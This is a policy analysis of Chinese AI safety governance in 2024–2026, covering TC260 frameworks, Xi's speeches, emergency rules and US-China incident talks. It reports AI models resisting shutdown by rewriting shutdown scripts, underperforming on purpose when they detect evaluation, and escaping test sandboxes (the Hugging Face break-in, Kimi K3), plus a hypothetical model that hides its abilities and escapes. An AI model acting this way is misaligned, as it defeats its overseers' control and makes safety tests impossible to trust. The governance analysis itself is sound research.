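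Better testing may be the year's most useful change for the advisers. At the conference, Zhou Bowen described a system for testing models and agents continuously, from development onwards. According to Triolo, Shanghai builds the tests while institutes in Beijing decide which risks to test for. Until recently the advisers could offer the leadership mostly arguments, but they are now better placed to offer test results on Chinese models, which officials would find harder to dismiss as foreign propaganda.

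The Politburo's lecture programme suggests that it gave other subjects priority. In January 2026 CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, became the first lecturer from a CnAISDA member institution since the network's launch, but he spoke about the industries of the future. In July a planner from the Central Military Commission lectured on modernising the armed forces, and Xinhua reported that Xi called at that session for more military use of unmanned intelligent technology.

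In May 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold government talks on AI. Asia Society thinks these talks could push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few CnAISDA members and give them more authority. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side at the previous talks, in Geneva in 2024.

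## What official documents say about AI dangers and emergencies

Chinese leaders and regulators wrote more about AI's dangers in 2026 than in 2024, and more plainly. Officials now have to work with this wording, wherever it came from, because ministries use a phrase from Xi or a line in a five-year plan to decide what to draft, and local governments use it to anticipate what their superiors may ask about.

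### From the 2024 plenum to Xi's Shanghai speech

In July 2024 the party's Central Committee adopted a long decision on reform, which included a clause calling for a system to supervise AI safety. The clause appears in a passage on public safety, near others about disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and medicines, and biosecurity. The committee seems to have regarded AI as one more source of accidents that a competent government should control, but the decision does not describe those accidents.

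Xi said more about AI's dangers at the Politburo study session of April 2025, though he spoke mostly about catching up. Xinhua summarized his remarks in six paragraphs. The first four cover research, chips, data and government support. In the fifth, which turns to the dangers, Xi called both the opportunities and the risks of AI unprecedented but named no particular risk.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, sets policy until 2030. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis from Concordia AI's newsletter, counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan. The planners repeated Xi's formula of monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, but the only dangers they named were data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. They also called for "exploring pathways" to artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI most likely to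 cause a severe emergency. The term roughly means AI that matches people at most mental tasks, although the Chinese term is looser than the English one.

Xi used the term "loss of control" about future technologies in general at a study session in January 2026, as Rebecca Arcesati explains in DigiChina's forum. In Shanghai that July, he applied it to AI. He also told the authorities to watch both the "intrinsic" and the "derivative" risks of AI and said that it should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Xi gave AI safety a prominent place in the speech, whereas Chinese leaders used to mention it near the end or in a catch-all phrase. He had spoken about AI safety at some length a few days earlier, at a national science conference.

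It is less clear what Xi meant by "loss of control". *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua, found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI. It gives two senses: a machine fails to work as its rules or users require, or people lose the ability to manage it. Arcesati thinks Xi probably meant misbehaving systems, and sees no clear sign that the leadership shares foreign researchers' worry about AI with goals of its own. An essay published the day before the speech in the party's main theory journal added a third sense, in which human control includes preserving people's own judgement. A minister told to prevent loss of control could test AI agents more strictly or limit schoolchildren's use of chatbots, and claim to be obeying Xi in either case.

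In the same speech, Xi renewed his support for open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China takes this to mean that Beijing isn't ready to give up open models despite the safety concerns. Keeping them is in tension with a promise of permanent human control.

### Three frameworks in three years

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* lists risks and suggested precautions in more detail than any speech. The committee has issued a new version every September since 2024, and the treatment of loss of control changes considerably between v1.0 (2024) and 3.0 (2026). For the 2025 version, The Straits Times compares the wording, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses the precautions.

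| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people might lose control | AI obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | AI improves itself ever faster; models break rules to finish their tasks |
| Place in the text | Last of the ethical risks | One of five guiding principles | Guiding principle, preface and list of model flaws |
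| Main precautions | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | Circuit breakers, "one-click control", final decisions by people | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

In 2024 the committee offered little protection against the danger it had described. It listed two precautions for ethical risks, one of which was to check training data and outputs for discrimination, and neither would stop an AI that was copying itself across the internet.

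The 2025 version took extreme risks more seriously. According to The Straits Times, a commentary on the CAC's website said the new principle of preventing loss of control concerned threats to human survival, and mentioned a scenario of AI "breaking loose". The committee also worried that terrorists could learn from AI how to make biological or chemical weapons. Hong Yanqing, a Beijing law professor, counted these extreme risks among the most important changes. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, emphasises a different change, the shift from a fixed list of risks to precautions for every stage of a system's life.

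In 2026 TC260 began to describe loss of control partly as a present concern. The preface states that AI already shows signs of improving itself in a self-accelerating way, and calls for vigilance in case the speed and direction of progress go beyond what people can predict and control.

A box in the same document lists things that models have already done, according to industry reports:

- Some kept working after a user ordered them to shut down, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script.
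- Some noticed that they were being evaluated, and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real systems outside it, in order to get better scores.

The committee concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust. The last item resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. If the item was written with that incident in mind, it took about two months for a foreign incident to be reflected in Chinese guidance. The 2004 laboratory regulation took almost seven months, but a regulation is much harder to write than a text box in a guidance document.

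Deceiving testers now appears in the same list of model flaws as made-up answers and vulnerability to malicious instructions. This presents it as an ordinary engineering fault, which officials may well accept as a problem even if they would dismiss talk of human extinction.

The revised document also widens the set of risks on which the authorities should act promptly. The 2024 version listed national security, the public interest and individual rights, and the new one adds human survival and development. But its principle on preventing loss of control gives misbehaving agents as the main example, which is narrower than the previous year's commentary. It also repeats Xi's formula about monitoring, warning and response, and ends with his phrase about human control, which he had used in Shanghai two months earlier.

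The principles set out their order of priorities in one long opening sentence, which calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risk the starting point and the goal. Near its end, the same sentence proposes studying shared rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risk. This counts as progress, because the 2024 version also put innovation first but did not mention catastrophic risk. But studying rules is a modest commitment, and if "shared" means shared with other countries, Beijing could also wait for an international agreement before acting at home.

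Companies may ignore all of this. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) quotes Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, who calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. Earlier versions led to firmer rules. Ten days after the release of 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks, and Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into standards much faster than the United States does. Yet the standards they report as already in force deal with labels on AI-generated content, which was also the easiest part to agree on.

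### The security minister's list

Chen Yixin's article on AI risks came out on 13 September 2026, one day before Framework 3.0. It appeared in a journal of the CAC, which also supervised the framework. The minister of state security nevertheless had a rather different set of worries. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, lists his six risks:

- threats to political, institutional and ideological security, which Chen put first;
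- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- espionage and data leaks;
- American technology controls and monopolies;
- decisions by algorithms in the running of society;
- the effects of AI on military operations.

Under the second heading, Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

None of the six dangers involves an AI acting outside human command. That may only reflect Chen's job, since his ministry looks for enemies and a model that deceives its own developer has no foreign government behind it. Still, security agencies have a faster route to the top leaders than TC260 does, so Xi could easily hear their view of the danger first.

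The two texts overlap most on hacking. TC260 devotes a group of risks and a second box to it, and warns that an agent with a legitimate task might attack a computer system without being told to. In a severe case, this could cause widespread disruption without warning. A test result showing a Chinese model breaking into networks would therefore worry both the standards committee and the security ministry, while one showing a model lying to its testers would fit only the committee's list.

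The committee and the minister also agree about foreign export controls. Framework 3.0 lists them among the inherent safety risks of AI because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official can write at length about AI *anquan* while thinking mostly of American sanctions. How often the word appears is therefore a poor measure of concern about catastrophe.

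### How AI fits into China's emergency system

Xi's formula of monitoring, warning and response comes from the system China uses for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. The Emergency Response Law of 2007 divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, monitoring and issuing warnings, containing the damage and rescuing people, and rebuilding. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Chinese, American and British universities, examines how AI fits into these phases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues published the later version in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026).

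In February 2025 the central authorities added AI security to the national emergency plan, in a list of areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". The list also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security. Zhang and colleagues take the addition as a sign that Beijing is seriously considering AI catastrophes, which they define as events causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They may be right, but data leaks rarely kill anyone, so being on the list doesn't necessarily mean that Beijing has catastrophes in mind.

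TC260 also released a guide to emergencies in generative AI services, as a draft in December 2024 and in final form in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into four levels of severity and ten types, including cyberattacks that use AI and tampering with models. It sets out what a company should do in each of the four phases, and recommends that companies automatically monitor user inputs and model outputs.

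| Phase | What Chinese authorities already ask for | What Zhang and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Registration and a security assessment before public release | Danger thresholds, with safeguards agreed in advance |
| Monitoring and early warning | Automatic monitoring of questions and answers | Regular tests for dangerous abilities; a watch on data centres for models that copy themselves |
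| Response and rescue | Quick action against known incidents | Suspension of access to the model, also inside the company |
| Recovery and reconstruction | A review of how the company responded | Inquiries without blame; drills based on past incidents |

Zhang and colleagues find that China has rules for assessing models and reporting incidents, but that its measures to prevent a catastrophe during development remain underdeveloped. The first two phases lack working thresholds, which are rules of the form "if a model can do X, the developer must do Y". For example, one threshold could be that if a model gives an amateur substantial help in making a dangerous virus, the developer must not release the model until new safeguards work. The developer has to choose X and Y before it sees the test results, when it has less reason to bend the rule.

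Such rules are only voluntary in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a framework with "yellow lines", beyond which a developer should add protection and oversight, and "red lines", beyond which it may have to restrict further work or release. Three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 summit in Seoul to publish their own thresholds. None had done so by the end of 2025, and neither had five of the 17 foreign signatories.

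Thresholds have weaknesses, some of which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They work only for dangers that somebody has foreseen and can measure, and a company that evaluates its own models may underreport the risks. Companies can also drop their commitments. Anthropic, which published the first policy of this kind in 2023, dropped its promise to pause development in February 2026.

Zhang and colleagues want China to adopt these policies, so they have some reason to stress what is missing. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, described a similar gap after Framework 3.0 came out. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), he said that China urgently needed regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails, and of training data and open-source components that somebody might have tampered with. In March 2026 Miao Wei, a former head of MIIT, proposed an emergency mechanism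 for AI that would involve many departments and include regular drills, so China probably did not already have one.

### One dangerous test result and the rules that apply to it

Suppose the Shenzhen company's new model, which hides its abilities from testers, also escapes its isolated environment during a test, and the engineers stop it before it does any harm.

The Shenzhen company ran that test voluntarily, and it might not do so again. Developers must pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public, and the national standard for these assessments covers 31 risks, from forbidden content and discrimination to unreliable service. The standard sets numerical pass marks, so Chinese regulators clearly know how to write thresholds. But it has no tests for dangerous abilities, which Zhang and colleagues would have to add. An earlier text, from February 2024, told developers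 to pay close attention to long-term risks such as AI that copies itself or helps to make weapons, but this did not become a required test.

The managers must then decide whether they have an incident to report. TC260's guide is for providers of AI services, and this model isn't a service yet. The ten types of incident come from a general 2023 cybersecurity standard, so someone has to judge whether deception by a company's own model fits any of them. If the managers conclude that the engineers found and fixed a bug, they won't report it.

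Even if officials treat deception by an unreleased model as an incident, they might not rate it as serious. Framework 3.0 grades risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. An unreleased model has no users, so it would probably score low on the last two, however deceptive it was. The incident could also rank low on the guide's four levels of severity if officials judge severity by the damage done.

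It is also unclear how quickly companies should report an AI incident, and to whom. In 2024 TC260 advised service providers to report incidents "promptly" to the "competent authorities". By contrast, the 2004 laboratory regulation requires laboratories to report to the county health department within two hours. A Californian law in force since January 2026 gives AI developers 24 hours to report an incident that puts lives in imminent danger. A company in Shenzhen could reasonably call the city government, the provincial CAC office or the police, and the city government has its own reasons not to pass the report beyond the city.

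If the result does reach the CAC in Beijing, officials there have no agreed threshold to compare it with. They could ask experts, who might disagree. *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (郑, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese financial newspaper, offers one possible answer. It separates three questions: what a model did in a test, how likely and how harmful a repetition would be, and what the government should do about it. It takes the risk seriously but argues that isolated breaches under special test conditions don't prove that AI is out of control and don't justify a halt to all research. This is sensible about any one result, but without a threshold, officials could give the same answer to each later result.

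The CAC could refuse to register the model, but the company could still use it internally. Developers would build the circuit breakers described in Framework 2.0, and because the framework is non-binding, it gives no official the power to order their use. If the company had already released the model openly, it could do little even if it cooperated, because, as TC260 acknowledges, nobody can update every copy of an open model.

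For the recovery phase, Zhang and colleagues recommend inquiries without blame, because engineers speak more freely when they won't be punished. But after SARS the authorities disciplined nearly 1,000 officials, and the investigators of the Wenzhou train crash held 54 people responsible. A manager who expects an inquiry like those has a strong reason to dismiss early evidence of danger as a bug.

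Most of these gaps would not exist if the model had escaped and shut down a hospital's computers. The event would clearly count as an incident, its severity would be obvious, and the police would know whom to question. China's emergency rules for AI work best after harm has occurred in China, and they give the least guidance on test results, which are the evidence most likely to come first.

### Real concern or a bid for standing?

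The texts could reflect real concern. Sheehan and Singer argue that Framework 2.0 was meant mainly for Chinese regulators and developers. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event the week before the UN General Assembly, where China presented a different and vaguer AI initiative. Version 3.0 came out at the same annual event, and research bodies under the CAC helped write it. Xi also raised loss of control at a Politburo session six months before he mentioned it to foreigners. Lu thinks Chinese officials saw the dangers of advanced models as distant when China's models lagged, and began to take those dangers more seriously as China's models approached the frontier.

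China's wish for international standing explains other features. Xi spoke about AI slipping out of control at a conference with many foreign guests, in the week that China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization. Framework 3.0 promotes that organisation by name and has an official English translation. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents the series as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal. Lu sees a real shift in Beijing's attitude, but also thinks that a country that wants to lead on AI has to show that it shares other countries' fears. The box on misbehaving models names no developer, which spared Moonshot AI some embarrassment because its Kimi K3 had got round a British test sandbox the month before.

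These motives can coexist, but a simpler explanation fits the texts at least as well. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Someone who believes this can sincerely worry about deceptive models and still put innovation first, because they expect ordinary testing and standards to be enough. This belief is easy to hold while nothing has gone badly wrong, and it would explain why the documents list many risks but call for only mild precautions.

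Standards would be better evidence of the leadership's sincerity than speeches. If the leadership is worried, required tests for self-replication, deception and help with weapons should appear within a year or two. Schaefer expects Xi's speech to lead to stricter testing before release. The record so far is discouraging, because the February 2024 warning about such dangers led to no tests, while the rules on content became steadily more precise.

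Official texts also can't show how leaders rank the listed dangers. Framework 2.0 covers almost 30 risks without ranking them. Outsiders also don't see the internal reports and written instructions in which real alarm would probably appear first. A leader frightened by a test result might say less in public, as the health authorities did in January 2020 while they secretly prepared the provinces for a pandemic.

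The wording of Xi's Shanghai speech can still change how lower-level officials behave. Before 2026, an official who sent up a report on AI escaping human control risked looking eccentric, but now he can quote Xi to justify it. This may be the speech's most useful effect, because the channels that bypass local governments work best for dangers that Beijing has already named.

It will matter less if nobody uses the procedures, as happened in Wuhan in 2019 with the network for reporting unexplained pneumonia.

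## How Beijing reacted to evidence of AI danger in 2026

Between April and September 2026, several kinds of warning that had been hypothetical became real. An American company built a model that could find security holes on a large scale, AI agents broke out of a test in the United States, and a Chinese model got around a test environment in Britain. Then the head of a leading American developer called for a worldwide slowdown. None of this killed anyone in China, so the year shows how Beijing responded to weaker evidence about a technology that Chinese companies were also building, but not how it would respond to mass harm.

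### Mythos and the fear of American hackers

In April, Anthropic presented Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into software. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the model found bugs that had gone unnoticed for decades, along with thousands of other serious weaknesses. The US government temporarily barred foreign nationals from using it, including those who worked for Anthropic. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) says the release increased high-level concern about AI in both the US and China.

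Chinese officials privately worried that Mythos could become an offensive cyber weapon, according to *China champions open AI to the world* (Stan, 2026). They had no access to the model, so they could not check the foreign test result and could have dismissed it as advertising. A test result can evidently alarm Beijing without an accident, at least when it concerns a danger the state already recognises and a rival holds the dangerous model.

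The first visible Chinese response came from a company, the security firm 360. In late June, about two months after Mythos was released, 360 unveiled two models as its counterparts to Mythos. Between them, they are meant to detect threats, protect against them and exploit weaknesses in software. This makes sense as defence, since whoever finds a weakness first can fix it, but it also meant responding to a dangerous ability by building more of it.

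The state itself took longer to respond publicly. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos as a threat to critical infrastructure in his September article, five months after its release. The security services may well have gone beyond this statement in private, since a ministry repairing weak networks would have no reason to announce where they were.

### Consumer agents and the May guidelines

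Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, recalls a short-lived craze in China for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people without technical training were willing to try. Thorbecke adds that China's industry has put significantly more resources into agents, and that a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that their behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

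In May the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint guidelines on agents. According to The Straits Times, they told developers to get better at discovering, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour, and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The agencies named four risks:

- data poisoning, in which somebody slips corrupted material into the data a model uses;
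- manipulation of algorithms;
- weaknesses in the system;
- "operational loss of control".

Two months before Xi used the phrase "loss of control" about AI in Shanghai, the agencies applied it to products already on sale. They may have taken it from his January remarks on future technologies. The word "operational" suggests they were thinking of an agent that misbehaves while carrying out tasks, not one that threatens human survival.

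The Straits Times describes the guidelines as requirements, but joint opinions of this kind are guidance. An instruction to improve is also hard to enforce, because almost any company can claim to have improved. Still, of all Beijing's responses in 2026, the guidelines look most like a response to safety concerns. They dealt with Chinese products and gave China no advantage over another country, and their precautions would prevent some damage if developers followed them.

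No single event seems to have prompted Beijing's reaction, so there is no delay to measure between evidence and response. The evidence is also hard to classify. The closest category is a domestic incident without mass harm, because many people in China were using AI agents with known flaws.

### Talks about limiting access to Chinese models

In early July, Zafar relayed a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to China's leading models. They had also discussed using national security law to charge people who stole or leaked proprietary AI technology.

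Strict limits would be a large change for a country that gives away some of its best models. If officials were worried about misuse, they would want to keep dangerous abilities from everyone, including Chinese criminals. The proposed charges for leaks fit better with a worry about secrets, in which case officials would mainly want to keep foreigners out.

In April, Chinese regulators stopped Meta from buying the AI start-up Manus for $2 billion. The commerce ministry had opened its investigation in January, a month after Meta announced the deal, so reaching a binding decision took about three months.

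The talks with Alibaba and ByteDance are less certain than the Manus decision because the report of them relies on anonymous sources. Xi also renewed his support for open-source AI in Shanghai the same month. He is unlikely to have done so if the leadership had just decided to close the country's best models, so any limits that came out of the talks were probably narrow. Narrow limits could still matter. For example, Beijing could leave most models open and withhold only those that are very good at hacking, which would serve both purposes.

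### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face.

Officials in Beijing could conclude from this that agents can get out of the environments that companies build to contain them. They could also point to the usefulness of a Chinese model in the response. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face investigated the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because American models with tighter restrictions had proved less useful. This gave anyone in Beijing who opposed limits on open models a good example to cite.

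The clearest official response was the list of misbehaving models in Framework 3.0, about two months later. But TC260 updates the framework every September, so the timing is weak evidence of how urgent the committee thought the problem was. The State Council stopped approving nuclear plants five days after Fukushima, but that was a far larger accident than the break-in and, unlike the break-in, was seen on television in China.

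### Kimi K3 and the missing penalty

In August, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got round a test environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute.

Thorbecke credits the finding to an American firm, Frontier Security, while The Straits Times mentions only the institute. Either way, foreigners found the fault, which gave officials an excuse to doubt it. Kimi K3 is still a better test of Beijing's intentions than Mythos or the Hugging Face break-in, because the government had authority over the company that made the model.

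There is no good evidence that a penalty or a new rule followed. The Straits Times described the incident about a month later, in an article on how China was preparing for AI to escape human control, and reported no action against Moonshot. Thorbecke mentioned none in October either. But neither article was about enforcement, and a telephone call from the CAC to Moonshot would leave no public trace. The only visible sign that Beijing had noticed the incident was the list in Framework 3.0, which named no company.

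It would not be surprising if Moonshot escaped punishment. The national standard for assessing models before release had no test for dangerous abilities, so the company could have complied fully and still released a model that evades containment. Beijing may also have been reluctant to punish a company whose model, Kimi K3, had just come third in the world on a prominent index.

A new rule would have been more useful than a fine. The CAC could require developers to test whether a model tries to escape before they release it, and to report the result. The test would cost little and would not hold back a company whose model passed. If the standard still has no such test a year from now, that would suggest regulators learned little from Kimi K3.

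### The reply to Dario Amodei

On 12 September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay arguing for a global slowdown in AI development. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports his prediction that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. Amodei wrote that a slowdown would require cooperation with China. He also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, because he thought a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger.

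The next day, the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for cooperation and said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The ministry took two days to reject Amodei's expert argument, which was faster than Beijing's visible response to any of the year's incidents or test results.

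Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, notes that Beijing dismissed US calls for a slowdown while warning that AI threatened China's political, economic and social stability. The two positions can be reconciled because most of the dangers on Chen's list come from other people's AI, and someone who fears American models will not want Chinese ones to fall further behind.

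Amodei's essay was also a poor test of whether Beijing would ever accept a slowdown, because he was asking China to slow down while it was behind and asking Washington to keep it behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. American security agencies had accused Chinese developers only days before of copying abilities from American models, an accusation that China's commerce ministry called groundless. The offer also came from Amodei, not the US government. On 13 September, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down calls for a slowdown.

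Beijing might respond differently to a proposal for both countries to slow down equally, with some easing of chip restrictions. Nobody with the authority to make that offer seems to have done so.

Some people in China's industry had another reason to be unmoved. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged a need for balance. If many officials think this way, evidence from American models will have little influence in Beijing until Chinese models behave just as badly, and developers will then have less time to respond.

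### An incident channel with the United States

Beijing was much more willing to talk. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of government talks on AI safety, but Chow could find few details two months later. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, about four months after the summit, as part of trade negotiations in the United States.

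Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced another round of the AI dialogue in November and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the governments agreed to work on crisis communications between their armed forces, but describes no major breakthroughs.

The channel came without instructions. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, which makes its statements sound more dramatic than they are.)

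The most detailed Chinese account of what might come next is Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Someone close to the Chinese negotiating team told the account that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary proposed three tasks:

1. Agree on what counts as a major risk, and on which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
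2. Decide which incidents each government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to.
3. Put AI into the wider exchanges between the two countries, and let more countries have a say.

The first two tasks would also fill gaps in China's own rules, which lack danger thresholds and a clear reporting deadline. If negotiators settled these points with the Americans, Chinese regulators could adopt the same definitions. This is probably the most useful thing the talks could do for safety, but the commentary is not a negotiating text, and Beijing may not intend to go that far.

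Thorbecke doubts that the channel will be reliable. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, Beijing declined a call from the Pentagon on a crisis line. China stood accused then, as it would if a Chinese model escaped. Thorbecke also objects that a hotline only helps after something has gone wrong, and would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly.

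The channel could also fail if a Chinese company or city did not tell Beijing about an escape, because even honest officials cannot warn Washington about something they do not know.

It is also unclear who in Beijing is responsible for the dialogue. The foreign ministry led the Chinese side in 2024, but the 2026 dialogue began inside the trade negotiations. In October, a reporter asked when the next round would be and who would attend, and the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn. Trade negotiators may have more to bargain with than diplomats, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could easily interrupt their work on AI. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo also described the dialogue as integral to a stable relationship with the United States.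 The dialogue would probably suffer if that relationship got worse.

### What November produced

The United States had fairly specific hopes for the next round. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as wanting either side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff this warning channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

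The Chinese and US governments were quarrelling at the same time. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centres. The same day, a reporter asked Mao about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Mao replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Jiemian.

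Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. In Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi devoted one sentence to AI, calling for the two countries to coordinate against its security risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. He was repeating his message from Shanghai, this time to the United States, the government whose cooperation would matter most.

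American accounts went further. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Xinhua's account contains neither point. Xi may have agreed to them without wanting to publicise it, or the American side may have described a friendly exchange as a firm commitment. Until both governments publish the same words, it's safer to treat the agreement as a statement rather than a firm commitment.

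Even a firm promise about military decisions would not address most of the problem. It could prevent a war that a machine started by mistake, but would not apply to a company that trains a deceptive model. During the Shenzhen visit, Trump opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), so China was not the only obstacle to a stronger agreement.

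It is unclear whether the November round took place on time. On 24 November, a commentary in Caixin still described it as due that month and argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) notes that the trade truce between their countries expires on 10 January 2027. The two leaders will therefore have to divide their attention between AI and tariffs.

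### An AI law, still in preparation

A general AI law would be stronger evidence of Beijing's intentions than a summit. Officials promised one repeatedly in 2026, in language that became somewhat firmer:

- In March the justice minister said the government would speed up research on AI legislation that year.
- In July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported that China intended to accelerate the legislation itself.
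- In August a senior foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into a broader law, according to The Straits Times.
- On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC promised faster progress on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

The day after Wang spoke, Caixin noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI. In August, the legislature considered a chapter on autonomous vehicles in a revised road safety law, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). This fits China's habit of regulating one use of AI at a time.

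On 6 November legislators passed laws including ones on cross-border corruption, Antarctica and water, but none on AI. They also amended the Emergency Response Law, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) does not describe the changes. At the same session they ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, about four months after it was signed. But ratifying a treaty that China had designed was much easier than agreeing on duties for Chinese companies.

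An AI law might take roughly as long as the Biosecurity Law, which came into force a year and a half after its first reading. At that pace, an AI law first read in March 2027 would bind companies from about September 2028. A serious accident could shorten the process, especially as scholars have already written several drafts. Caixin reported on the latest, from Zhejiang University, in October.

### The year's warnings compared

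| Evidence in 2026 | Form of evidence | Main official response | Lag | Level of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | Test result, on an American model | Chen Yixin's article | 5 months | Statement |
| Spread of consumer agents | Closest to an incident at home without mass harm | Joint guidelines, May | No clear start | Non-binding guidance |
| Hugging Face, July | Incident abroad | Framework 3.0 | About 2 months | Non-binding guidance |
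| Kimi K3, August | Test result, on a Chinese model | Framework 3.0, without naming the company | About 1 month | Non-binding guidance |
| Amodei's essay, September | Expert argument | Rejection by the foreign ministry | 2 days | Statement |

None of Beijing's visible responses to these five warnings was a binding rule. That includes the talks with the United States, since an incident channel without agreed duties doesn't bind either government.

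The level of action Beijing took is better evidence than how quickly it responded, because Framework 3.0 was due in September anyway and officials need little time to reject an essay. However, the levels include only what Beijing made public.

### Safety, secrets or diplomacy?

The minister of state security singled out two American models rather than Moonshot's Kimi K3, the dangerous model Beijing could do something about. This suggests that safety wasn't Beijing's main motive. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Mythos, one of the American models, was much better at hacking than Kimi K3, and a sensible government worries most about the most capable attacker. But Kimi K3 was already available to anyone, including people who might attack Chinese networks.

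Beijing's desire to protect secrets and infrastructure explains more of its reactions. It fits the alarm over Mythos, the talks about leaks and the veto on the sale of Manus, which was the only one of these actions that a company had to obey. It doesn't explain why three agencies told Chinese developers to keep their agents under users' control, or why TC260 warned about models that deceive their testers, because neither problem involves foreign spies.

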